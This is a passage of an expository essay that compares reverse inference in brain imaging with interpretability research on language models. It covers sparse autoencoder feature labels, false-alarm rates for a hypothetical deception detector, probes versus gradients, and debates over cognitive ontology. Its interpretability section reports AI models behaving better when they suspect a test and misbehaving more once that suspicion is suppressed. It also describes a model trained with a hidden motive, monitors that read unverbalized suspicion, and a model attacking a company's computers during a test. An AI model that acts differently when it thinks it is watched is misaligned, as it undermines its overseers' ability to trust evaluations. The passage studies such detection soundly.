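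Testing a feature's description on new passages rarely reveals cases where the concept is present but the feature is inactive, because the contrasting passages are usually a random sample of those that don't activate the feature. If one in a thousand of these contains the concept, a sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of including one. So a "deception" feature can score very well on this test and still miss a large share of deception. Its inactivity may then be as weak as evidence about deception as inactivity in Broca's area is about language.

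Overlapping features are one source of errors like this, as when a French recipe involving chess activated none of the toy network's three features. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a simple statistical model of features. If a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no single weighted sum of the activity is enough to calculate the exact probability that the feature is present. A standard autoencoder uses only one such sum to detect each feature.

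### How often are the names wrong?

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help people check automated descriptions of features. They applied it to all 16,384 features of an autoencoder trained on one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model. Three language models each described every feature, and each description received three automated scores. Three interpretability researchers then spent about two hours each sorting the features into five categories: features that were well explained, features whose descriptions missed a spelling pattern, features whose descriptions missed a pattern of context, features that split a concept arbitrarily with another feature (like the "sta" pair), and "noisy" features with no coherent pattern. Each researcher gave a final category to about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

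| Researcher | Well explained | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 51% | 43% |
| Second | 46% | 45% |
| Third | 45% | 46% |

If the labels are correct, the names are right about half the time, and most of the failures are features that no name would fit. But nearly all of the labels came from the classifier, which was not very good, so the true share of noisy features could be well below 45%. Against a reference set of 233 features, the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29 on a measure that averages performance over the categories, where 1 is perfect, while labels assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65. One of the tool's developers made the reference set with help from a language model. Among the features that the researchers categorized by hand, 18% to 24% were noisy, although these weren't a random sample either, because the tool was designed to select typical and ambiguous cases.

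The study shows more clearly that the automated scores are bad at spotting noisy features. When Kim and colleagues applied the tool's default thresholds to the scores, without any human judgement, they identified 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and passed 58% of them as well explained. The three researchers identified 67% to 87% in their sessions. One of them wanted to type in a new text and see whether the feature responded, which the tool did not allow. That seems like the right check, since it would test the feature's name on cases chosen to prove it wrong.

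Researchers also start with a concept and search for features that correlate with it. They then face the same problem as brain imagers who test thousands of voxels at once. With 32,768 features and a 5% significance threshold, about 1,600 would pass by chance even if none were related to the concept. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) corrected for this when testing the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method gives each feature a synthetic twin that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the labels, and keeps only features that predict the labels clearly better than their twins. It kept 129 of the 512, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

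Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. A feature for names of actors would fail a test for sentiment but could still be a good feature. Passing the test also doesn't show that the model uses a feature to judge sentiment, because the labels describe the reviews and the test doesn't measure what the model does with them.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

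Suppose a model has an accurately labeled "deception" feature that is active in 90% of texts in which the model is deceptive and in 1% of the others. Its Bayes factor is 90/1 = 90, compared with Poldrack's 2.3 for Broca's area.

Suppose also that the model is deceptive in one text out of 10,000. In a million texts, we would expect:

- 100 deceptive texts, of which the feature flags 90
- 999,900 other texts, of which it flags 9,999

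Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or 0.9%. In terms of odds, the feature has raised them from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. This is a big change, but deception was so rare to begin with that the model is still almost certainly not being deceptive. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on the base rate and on the false-alarm rate:

| Deceptive texts | False-alarm rate | Bayes factor | Alarms that are right |
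|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 90 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 90 | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 90 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 18 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 9,000 | 47% |

The first row shows what a researcher would see on a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest texts. There, 99% of the texts that activate the feature are deceptive, compared with under 1% in use. The feature would still be useful for screening, because someone who reads only the flagged texts will find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones after reading about 10,000 texts instead of a million. But its activation doesn't justify concluding, for any one flagged text, that the model is being deceptive.

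A second feature would help if its errors were independent of the first's. Another Bayes factor of 90 would raise the odds to about 0.8:1, a probability of 45%. But two "deception" features that both respond to spy novels share most of their false alarms, so the second adds little.

Interpretability researchers can measure these rates much more easily than Poldrack could, because they can choose the texts and run as many as they like. They need many for the last row of the table, where the false-alarm rate is 0.01%, because 100,000 honest texts would produce only about ten false alarms.

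It is harder to know which texts are deceptive. Both the 90% and the 1% depend on whether the model is being deceptive, and the activity under study may be the only record of that. A false answer could be an honest mistake. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and record its features, but a feature that responds to the instruction itself will then seem to detect lying very well. Brain imagers have a version of this problem too, because they assign tasks and must assume that people carry them out using the process in question. But they can at least ask volunteers afterwards how they did the task, though their answers may be unreliable.

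Even good measurements of a feature apply only to texts like the ones used to make them. If the feature's false-alarm rate is 1% on web pages but 5% on conversations full of role-play and fiction, its Bayes factor drops from 90 to 18, as in the fourth row.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

If we had a reliable record of the process and a realistic sample of texts, we could infer from a feature's activity that the process is probably going on. We still couldn't infer whether the feature contributes to it. Researchers who train probes ran into this problem before sparse autoencoders became popular.

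In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained probes to predict categories that had been assigned to words arbitrarily. Sufficiently flexible probes could learn these categories too, so a probe's success on real grammatical categories might owe more to the probe's own learning than to the language model. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether models use the information that probes find. They removed the information a linear probe needed to identify a property, such as a word's part of speech, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy in identifying a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that property.

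A quantity can be readable from a model's activity even if the model does not use it. Suppose two numbers in the activity vector are always equal on natural text, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, and plotting the output against it gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Raising the first number by 1 would not change the output, though a researcher who had seen the plot might expect the output to rise by 1. More natural text would not reveal the mistake, because the two numbers differ only when someone intervenes.

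The example comes from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), who measured how much prediction and effect differ in practice in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, each with one sparse autoencoder, on eleven kinds of task, including naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. On 7,063 prompts, they scored features by how their activity varied with the model's confidence in the correct answer. They then altered the features on 1,755 other prompts and observed the effects.

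For each selected feature, they fitted a line relating its activity to the model's confidence and compared the line's slope with the gradient, which is how much the confidence changes, per unit, for a tiny push along the feature's direction. In an artificial network, one backward pass of the kind used in training computes this gradient. The median gradient was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the size of the slope, depending on the model, so the correlational slope typically overstated the effect of a push by a factor of 20 or more. The gradients matched the measured effects of small pushes almost exactly but became unreliable for very large ones.

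They also switched off single features and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the predicted direction. Among the ablations that had any effect, the gradients predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases and the fitted lines in 17% to 35%. The fitted lines' scores can fall below chance because a prediction of "no change" counted as wrong. In three of the four models, the fitted line predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected features, although the gradient showed one. Nearly all of those features were active only at earlier words, while the line used only the activity at the last word. Averaging activity over all positions fixed most of this problem, but the fitted lines still overstated the effects.

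Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that scored highest for this task barely changed the probability. Switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the right answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it only illustrates the pattern. In every combination of model and task, sets of features chosen by gradient changed the model's confidence more than sets chosen by correlation. One would expect gradients to be better at finding influential features, but the size of the gap still matters for the many researchers who pick features by correlation and then try to steer with them.

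Interpretability researchers can easily go beyond correlation by computing a gradient for a feature, which neuroscientists can't do for a brain region. Guo and colleagues regard correlation as a reasonable way to find candidate features, but want claims about an intervention to rest on evidence about that intervention. They also say that a gradient doesn't show that a feature is necessary for a behaviour or is the only mechanism behind it.

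### A model that suspects it is being tested

Tests that the AI company Anthropic ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 show what interventions can add. The tests put the model in simulated situations that gave it chances to misbehave. It behaved well, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well because it suspected a test, the results would be weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

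Anthropic tried to find out and described the attempt in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Researchers used transcripts of such scenarios to compare how active features were at different points in training. Some of the features whose activity had grown most seemed to represent fake or suspicious content.

Concluding that the model represented the scenario as a test, just because this feature was active, is a reverse inference with the usual weakness: the feature could be active for another reason. The scenarios were fake and often implausible, so a feature for contrived writing would be active even if the model didn't represent them as tests. The same feature might be active when the model reads a bad detective story. The procedure used to name the feature couldn't distinguish contrived writing from a suspected test, because nearly every text that a model would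 represent as a test is also contrived.

The researchers then suppressed these features and related directions while the model worked through the scenarios. The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and in some scenarios it misbehaved more. Activity alone could not provide this kind of evidence. It suggests that whatever the directions represent was responsible for some of the good behaviour, so the original test results were probably somewhat too favourable. The right name for the features may not matter much when deciding whether to trust those results. The speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about another research team's change of direction, puts this work first among the case studies behind the change.

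Whether the suppressed directions represent "this is a test" or "this is badly written" matters for the claim that the model *believed* it was being tested. Suppressing a representation of contrived writing could have the same effects, since a model that can't detect that a scenario is contrived may be less likely to mention a test or act carefully. Clumsy suppression could also make a model behave worse by damaging it. Pushing equally hard along unrelated directions can test for general damage, but it can't distinguish between the two representations. That would require checking whether the directions are more active in realistic tests or in contrived scenarios that aren't tests.

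### Tools that translate activity into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations in prose instead of using a list of named features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes in an activity vector and writes a few lines of English about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from this text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

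This objective does not require the text to be true, or even to be English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly train for faithfulness. Šekrst and Geld explain that two other parts of the training keep the text readable. The verbalizer first learns from Claude's summaries of the preceding text, and is then penalized for drifting too far from that style. The rebuilt vectors capture about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

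Šekrst and Geld argue that a good rebuild shows that the text *identifies* the activity, which is different from describing it. A number plate identifies a car without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the same point with an early result from a researcher named Chalnev. One of the tool's texts was enough to pick the right activity vector out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, against 0.1% by guessing. Yet ordinary linear probes classified the same vectors better than the tool did. Chalnev took the high score mostly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

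Some of the text is false. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbalizer generated a claim that the context contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that as training with the standard recipe continues, the texts become more useful for predicting what the model will do but also contain more unsupported details.

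Invented details about the context are easy to catch because anyone can check them against the source text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use this by training a tool to recover the source text from the activity, then having a separate model answer questions about the recovered text. Their method recovered the gist up to 17 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. But there is no source text to check when a description is about the model's reasoning, which is usually what people want to know about.

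Anthropic has used the tool to look for signs of suspicion that don't appear in its models' output. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the verbalizer produced sentences like "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" even when Claude had written nothing similar. Signs of such suspicion appeared in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In real conversations they appeared less than 1% of the time.

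The last two figures give a Bayes factor of more than 26 in favour of a transcript coming from the benchmark and not from ordinary use, but Anthropic already knew where the transcripts came from. To treat the figures as evidence that Claude *suspects* a test, we would need the false-alarm rate on benchmark problems that Claude does not suspect of being tests, and nobody has a list of those problems. The rate in ordinary conversations is a poor substitute, because the distinctive format of benchmark problems could prompt the verbalizer to write about tests.

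Besides comparing rates, Anthropic's researchers made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested. The measure changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. The objection seems correct, and it applies equally to the suppressed features in Sonnet 4.5.

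The tool allows a more specific intervention, because researchers can edit the text. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the verbalizer's text mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activity. Claude then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. This tests a particular word in the description, and a false description would probably fail. The test works well here because a planned rhyme has an obvious effect on the output. In another experiment, the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a text about even numbers, and the model's choices changed too. That result is consistent with the model having a belief about rewards, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit might have acted like an instruction in the prompt.

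One way to measure how often the tool reveals something true and hidden is to hide something deliberately. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a secret motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated investigators then tried to discover the motive without seeing the data used to instill it. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and less than 3% without it. Because the correct answer is known independently, this is better evidence of the tool's value than any number of plausible sentences. But the success rate is low, and an implanted motive may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident.

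*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic is relying more on such tools anyway. Its interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring only the written reasoning will miss more. Translating activity into text has also proved more tractable than producing complete accounts of a model's mechanisms. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translation tools in production, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

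Lindsey also wants to use interpretability to investigate incidents after they happen, such as a model's attack on a real company's computers during a test. The same evidence is more useful there than in monitoring. A monitor scans ordinary traffic for something that might occur once in 10,000 conversations, so even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms will far outnumber real detections. An investigator already knows that the model did something wrong and has perhaps three or four explanations to choose between, none of them very improbable. A Bayes factor of 10 can help a lot in choosing between them, provided someone has measured it.

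## Why is it disputed that tasks pick out mental functions?

To measure how selective a brain region is for a mental process, a researcher has to know when people are using that process, but neuroscientists know only which task they assigned. For example, the "language" comparisons Poldrack counted in BrainMap involved tasks that researchers had filed under language. If those tasks have no single process in common, a Bayes factor calculated from them doesn't measure selectivity for any particular process.

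### Subtracting one task from another

Researchers were inferring mental processes from tasks long before brain imaging. In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people making the same response to every signal, and also timed them choosing a response based on the signal. Choosing took longer, and Donders treated the difference as the time needed to tell the signals apart and pick a response. Brain imaging researchers similarly subtract the activity measured during one task from the activity during another. Both methods assume that a process can be added to a task without changing the other processes, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion.

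Suppose volunteers see either an object or a meaningless coloured shape. They either say "yes" to whatever appears or name it (for a shape, they name its colour). These invented numbers are the signal in one brain region:

| | Says "yes" | Names it |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shape | 10 | 12 |
| Object | 15 | 24 |

Naming adds 2 to the signal when people look at shapes, and seeing an object adds 5 when they only say "yes". If neither process affected the other, naming an object would give 10 + 2 + 5 = 17. The signal is actually 24, so the other 7 units come from combining the two processes. A researcher who ran only the bottom row would find a difference of 9 and credit all of it to naming.

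Karl Friston and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* (1996). They found a region in the left temporal lobe whose response to objects depended on whether people were naming them. Researchers can detect this interaction by running all four conditions, but not by running only two. Even with all four, they can't tell which of the processes changed.

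Even if pure insertion holds, the two tasks should differ in only one process, which is hard to arrange because every task draws on several. Psychologists call this task impurity. Naming a picture involves seeing it, recognizing it, finding the word and moving the mouth. Saying "yes" to the same picture controls for seeing and some of the speaking. But naming is also harder, so any region that becomes more active with effort will remain after the subtraction and may be given a label like "word retrieval".

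### A task and what it is meant to measure

In psychology, a construct is the function that a task is meant to measure. One example is response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action one is about to perform. The textbook way to measure it is the stop-signal task. *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) uses this task to show how much a researcher has to assume. Volunteers press a key whenever they see a face, for example, unless a stop signal follows. People who need longer to stop supposedly have weaker response inhibition, and researchers associate poor scores with impulsivity, attention deficit disorder and addiction.

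Researchers can't directly time a response that a person successfully withholds, so they infer how long stopping took by treating the task as a race between a "go" process and a "stop" process. Suppose a person's median response without a stop signal comes 450 milliseconds after the face. When we sound a tone as the stop signal 200 milliseconds after the face, the person fails to stop half the time. If the tone leaves the go process unchanged, the stop process must finish at about 450 milliseconds, in time to prevent only the slower half of the responses. Stopping therefore took about 450 − 200 = 250 milliseconds.

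This assumption is pure insertion again. It predicts that failed stops will be quicker than average, because they should come from the faster half of the responses. Patrick Bissett and colleagues, including Gordon Logan, who had helped develop the race model in the 1980s, reported severe violations of this assumption. Failed stops were slower than ordinary responses, mostly when the stop signal came early. So the score can be inaccurate even if everyone agrees that the task requires response inhibition.

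Constructs and tasks also rarely match one to one. *How to build a cognitive ontology*, a recent proposal for classifying tasks, gives working memory as an example. Two standard measures of working memory are the forward digit span task, in which people repeat a list of digits, and the n-back task, in which they respond when the current item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. The two may measure different things, since the n-back task requires people to keep updating what they hold in mind. Conversely, researchers use the Wisconsin card-sorting task, in which the sorting rule changes without warning, to measure both working memory and the ability to switch between tasks.

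Strict operationalists avoided the difficulty by defining each capacity as whatever a particular task measures. Under this definition, no two tasks can measure the same capacity, and we can't use the stop-signal task to measure whether someone can stop drinking after two glasses of wine. Most psychologists want their constructs to apply outside the laboratory, so they need some other way to decide which tasks belong together.

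### Three problems that depend on one another

In the Simon task, people press a left or right button according to, say, the colour of a shape, which may appear on either side of the screen. They respond more slowly when the correct button is on the opposite side from the shape. The usual explanation is that they start preparing a response on the shape's side and then have to suppress it. If so, the Simon task measures response inhibition too. But one could also describe it as a test of how people select a response. People do quite different things in the two tasks, and Francken and colleagues think that psychologists group them together mostly by intuition, partly because both seem to take the same kind of mental effort.

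How do we know that a task measures a given capacity, and when do two tasks measure the same one? Francken and colleagues call this the operationalization problem. A natural answer is that two tasks engage the same capacity if they use the same neural mechanism, and that we should split the capacity in two if the mechanisms differ. There are precedents for splitting. Memorizing a list of words and recalling a childhood experience both count as remembering, but Kathleen McDermott and colleagues found that they activate partly different brain regions.

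Suppose, as an invented finding, that a frontal region sends a signal in both tasks that suppresses a prepared movement. The signal halts all movement in the stop-signal task, but in the Simon task it holds back one hand and leaves the other free. We count one mechanism if we describe it as "a frontal region suppresses a prepared movement", but two if we describe it in more detail. This is the abstraction problem. Insisting on full detail doesn't solve it, because no two brains are identical cell for cell, nor is one brain at two different moments, so every instance would be its own kind of mechanism.

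We therefore have to ignore some differences, and it makes sense to ignore those that don't matter for what we want to explain. A doctor who wants to reduce impulsive behaviour with a drug that acts on the frontal region could treat the two mechanisms as one, but a scientist who wants to know how people choose between their hands would have to distinguish them. But what we want to explain is the capacity, and we looked at the brain because we didn't know where one capacity ended and another began.

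The boundary problem is to decide what belongs to the mechanism. People can't obey a stop signal without hearing it. If hearing the tone is part of the mechanism, then the stop-signal and Simon tasks have different mechanisms, because the Simon task has no tone. If hearing is only a background condition, like the blood supply, the tasks may share a mechanism. In practice, researchers would subtract the activity measured in a control task, where people hear the tone but don't have to stop, and assign whatever remains to the mechanism. But someone who chooses that control has already decided that hearing the tone isn't part of response inhibition. That is a decision about what the stop-signal task measures, which is the operationalization problem again.

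Francken and colleagues accept that this is circular but deny that the circle is vicious, because researchers can return to the first problem with different tasks. In their example from vision, some experiments suggested that when people expect to see something, their brains suppress the expected signal in early visual areas, while others suggested that their brains sharpen it. Both processes use expectations to make sense of a noisy image, so researchers who described them coarsely could have counted them as one mechanism. Peter Kok and colleagues then devised a new task, in which a sound signalled which pattern of stripes to expect, and the results favoured sharpening. The study of temperature progressed similarly. People began with the feeling of heat, a poor guide, and gradually improved their instruments and their concept of temperature together.

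This seems to describe how sciences improve, but repeated adjustment only makes tasks, capacities and mechanisms fit each other better. Francken and colleagues themselves say the process might stop too early, at a set of categories that no small change would improve, even though a very different set would fit better.

The philosopher Beate Krickel raises a further objection to reading mental categories off neural mechanisms, which she calls the triviality problem. The brain presumably has some mechanism for everything a person can do, including naming animals whose names begin with a vowel, which nobody would call a basic mental function. A careful enough subtraction might even produce a map for it. If every category has a mechanism, good or bad, then finding one is no evidence that the category is good. Gessell (2021) makes the point with a fictional neuroscientist named Hermann, who looks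 for the neural correlates of the main constructs in Immanuel Kant's psychology and, using the same methods as other neuroscientists, finds them with little difficulty.

Krickel still thinks mechanisms provide indirect evidence about which categories best organize what people do. If one mechanism handles both stopping and the Simon task, a drug or injury that affects performance on one should also affect performance on the other. A category that includes both tasks would support such predictions, while a category like "animals beginning with a vowel" would support hardly any. Checking whether a category supports such predictions is a better test than checking whether a mechanism exists, and Hermann's faculties could fail it.

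### Are language and memory separate?

A current dispute involves all three problems. Researchers have mostly studied language and memory separately, perhaps because of famous patients who lost mainly one or the other. In *Language and/or memory*, Piai, Madan and Francken (2025) ask whether the two are separate domains. They concentrate on word retrieval, which includes finding the name of a thing, and episodic memory retrieval, such as recalling that a word was on a list studied earlier.

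They review several findings that link the two:

- Three people with damage to the hippocampus had had severe amnesia for more than 17 years but showed no typical language problems on standard tests. They nevertheless named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did.
- People with primary progressive aphasia, a disease in which language is the first thing to decline, did worse than healthy people on tests of episodic memory, even when the tests used images instead of words.
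- Neurosynth's brain maps for "language" and "memory" had a correlation of 0.37.
- In electrical and magnetic recordings, both kinds of retrieval go with weaker rhythms at about 8 to 25 cycles per second in temporal and frontal areas, and stronger ones at about 2 to 8 cycles per second deep in the temporal lobe.

Piai and colleagues first conclude from the last finding that people use the same "neuronal infrastructure" for both kinds of retrieval. Later in the paper, they re-examine this claim and find that it rests on assumptions they had not stated or defended.

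The amnesic patients show how much depends on the choice of task. Their language seems intact on standard tests but not on a more demanding naming test. The abstraction problem arises because two tasks may activate the same areas in fMRI while the electrical activity in those areas differs. Researchers using fMRI would then group together two abilities that researchers using electrodes would separate. An example of the boundary problem is that the rhythms at 8 to 25 cycles per second weaken before the picture appears, when the start of a sentence such as "The farmer milked a" has already suggested the word. This weakening could be part of retrieving the word or a state that merely makes retrieval easier.

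The question is also ambiguous. It could be whether language is the same thing as memory, a kind of memory, part of memory or dependent on it, or whether one influences the other. Piai and colleagues conclude that similar rhythms are compatible with most if not all of these possibilities. Two different programs can read from the same disk even if neither is part of the other.

They also polled the audience at the workshop where they presented this material, and 89 people answered at least some of the questions. Most respondents thought overlapping activity was not a good criterion for treating the two as one domain, and most said the same of joint impairment after brain damage. The poll was informal, but overlapping activity and joint impairment are two of the main kinds of evidence the field relies on.

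### Keep the categories, replace them or have several?

Much of the dispute comes from an expectation that each mental function will have its own part of the brain. Viola traces this expectation to phrenology in *The Debate on Cognitive Ontology*. Researchers who find no such match between functions and brain parts disagree about what to give up.

In *Refocusing neuroscience*, Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022) argue against organizing brain research around terms like "attention", "memory" and "emotion", which they call "epistemically sterile". They complain that researchers reason in a circle when they define emotional processing by the structures of the "emotional brain", such as the amygdala, and then assign a structure to the emotional brain because it has a role in fear. Their main argument is anatomical. Part of the amygdala exchanges signals with areas all over the cortex, including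 ones that textbooks associate with reasoning or movement, and they think such widespread connections are incompatible with separate mental functions. They propose studying the circuits behind natural behaviours instead. For example, a grazing animal that notices a distant predator may go on eating while keeping its distance, and will run if the danger increases. Pessoa and colleagues call this threat assessment, and it combines what we would ordinarily call perception, memory, emotion and decision.

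The charge of circularity is fair, but better definitions could answer it. The anatomical argument is weaker than it looks, because parts with different functions also need to exchange signals, often a great many. "Threat assessment" is itself a category with the same operationalization problem, because researchers still have to decide whether a mouse that freezes at a smell and a person who avoids a dark street are both doing it. Krickel and Goddu point out in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology* that radical proposals need a good basis for their new categories and a reason to think that these are still categories of *cognition*. This applies especially to categories that researchers derive statistically from brain data.

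Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, would keep mental categories even where they don't match neural ones, because psychologists often classify by a person's surroundings and history and neuroscientists usually don't. For example, two people might picture the same childhood fire with their brains in exactly the same state, though one was there and the other has only heard the story many times. Only the first is remembering the fire. If mental categories depend on facts like this, we shouldn't expect them to match categories based on what is inside the skull. García, Salcedo-Gómez and Vázquez-del-Mercado (2024), in *Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds*, reach a similar view by a different argument. They hold that psychologists can classify capacities by function, independently of neuroscience, although explaining those capacities probably requires some neuroscience.

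This is a good reason not to discard "memory" just because no region matches it, but it doesn't help much with response inhibition. A volunteer who does the stop-signal task and then the Simon task has the same history and surroundings both times, and we want to know whether the same thing happens inside the person. Khalidi's position also allows us to reject some categories on the current list. For him, a category is real if it picks out something with regular causes and effects, so that we can use it to explain and predict, and "attention" might fail that test however psychologists define it.

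There may be no single correct list of mental functions. The philosophers Joseph McCaffrey and Jessey Wright argued in 2022 for taxonomic pluralism, the view that different classifications can be right for different purposes. A doctor who wants to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease may need a different concept of memory from a scientist who studies how neurons store information. Piai and colleagues lean towards this view, and Francken and colleagues accept a version in which every classification must still respect the actual causes. The danger is that researchers can always defend a category that fails at one purpose by saying it serves another. They can guard against this by stating the purpose, and what the category should predict, before they collect the data. Even then, pluralism doesn't settle which classification is right for a single purpose, such as predicting whether a drug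 will help with two different tasks.

Others would begin by classifying tasks. Burnston, in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that functions like attention and memory are heuristics for finding differences between tasks that may affect how the brain processes information. On this view, the processing in a particular task, rather than a function, explains the behaviour, and there need not be a fact about which function the person was using. Researchers could find out how the Simon task differs from the stop-signal task, and what changes in the brain as a result, even if there is no answer to whether the Simon task engages response inhibition.

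*How to build a cognitive ontology* turns the idea into a procedure:

1. Collect the tasks that published papers use to study a concept, such as working memory.
2. Group the tasks in several ways, for instance by their history in the literature, by the brain activity they produce and by how similar experts think they are.
3. Combine the groupings, giving more weight to those that matter most for the purpose at hand.
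4. Test the combined grouping in its intended use.
5. Name the groups.

In a hypothetical example, the procedure splits working memory tasks into "maintenance" and "manipulation". Brain data are one criterion among several, so the procedure doesn't rely on neural mechanisms alone.

The paper presents this as a way to group behaviour without presupposing a list of mental functions. But the first step collects tasks from papers about "working memory", so the choice of tasks still depends on the inherited category. A task that draws on the same process is left out if its users describe it as a test of attention. Starting from all tasks could fix this, but the project would be much larger. The paper also leaves the details of weighing and testing to future research. Most of the disagreement will probably recur over those details, since people who trust brain data will choose different weights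 from people who trust experts.

Realists such as Khalidi would object that some tasks belong together because they share an underlying cause, whatever weights we choose. The paper replies that anyone who looks for this cause in the brain will face the abstraction and boundary problems. That is a good reply to someone who wants to derive categories from the brain, but Khalidi doesn't want to do that.

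Krickel and Goddu offer a proof of concept for a realist alternative borrowed from biology. Biologists count a bat's wing and a human arm as the same trait because they share ancestry and structure, but they don't count a dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin as the same trait, although both are used for swimming. Similarly, under their proposal, two capacities would count as one if the same developmental mechanism produced them. That mechanism includes the animal's interactions with its environment.

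### The case for localizers

Some familiar categories have held up better in the brain than these arguments might suggest. In 2006 Rebecca Saxe, Matthew Brett and Nancy Kanwisher defended the use of localizers in their paper *Divide and conquer*. Functional regions aren't in exactly the same place in everyone, so researchers who align brains by anatomy and average them can find an overlap that no individual has. Suppose one region responds only to language and its neighbour only to difficult tasks, and a voxel falls in the first region in half the volunteers and in the second in the rest. On average, the voxel responds at half strength to both, even though it responds to only one in each person. Saxe and colleagues recommended running a localizer on each person, marking the voxels that respond, and measuring how those voxels respond to other tasks in separate data.

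In 2011, Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher tested whether the brain's language regions also respond to other tasks. They located these regions by comparing responses to reading sentences with responses to reading strings of made-up words. The regions responded little or not at all to arithmetic, working memory tasks, tests of cognitive control and music, all of which earlier studies had linked to the same areas. Kyle Mahowald and Fedorenko later showed that an individual's language responses are stable from one scanning session to another.

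The localizer compares sentences with made-up words, which differ in more than one way. Sentences have grammar and meaning, and they are also more interesting. The later tests deserve more weight because they rule out particular alternatives. For example, if the regions responded to effort in general, they should have responded to hard arithmetic, but they did not. We still don't know whether the regions process grammar, meaning or both, so "language" may be too coarse a category, but it does seem to mark a real division in the brain. The results are also compatible with the links that Piai and colleagues describe, since regions selective for language could still depend on the hippocampus to retrieve a rare word.

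The other well-known case is theory of mind, the ability to think about what other people think. Saxe and Kanwisher's 2003 localizer compares stories about someone with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph. Both require tracking a representation that no longer matches the world, but only the first involves a mind. Several regions respond more to the belief stories, notably the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear. In 2006 Saxe and Lindsey Powell found that this region responded much more to descriptions of a person's thoughts than to descriptions of the person's appearance or bodily sensations such as hunger.

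Friston and colleagues published a critique of localizers alongside the defence. They argued that a region's role may depend on what else the person is doing, so a region marked during one task may do something different in the next. They preferred to build the localizer's comparison into the main experiment, using all combinations of conditions as in the naming example, so that any interaction would show up. The two methods are compatible, because researchers can run the full design and still analyse it within regions they located separately in each person.

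The most direct test of the defence has come from studies of the right temporoparietal junction. In 2008 Jason Mitchell reported that the region picked out by the belief stories also responded when people had to shift their attention to an unexpected place, which would make it a poor indicator of theory of mind. The following year Jonathan Scholz, Saxe and colleagues scanned the area at higher resolution and found two neighbouring regions, one for each task. Khalidi doubts that dividing regions more finely will always work, because some single neurons in a roundworm appear to have both sensory and motor functions. Even a part as small as a neuron can have two functions, then, but this is little evidence about whether this part of the human brain does.

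## Do human mental categories match functional units in language models?

Neuroscientists use tests called localizers to find the brain regions involved in language and theory of mind. Researchers have run these tests on language models to see whether the same categories pick out functional units there. But if a test measures something other than what its name suggests, researchers who look for the units behind a good score will find the units responsible for whatever the test does measure.

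### What it takes for a model to have a capability

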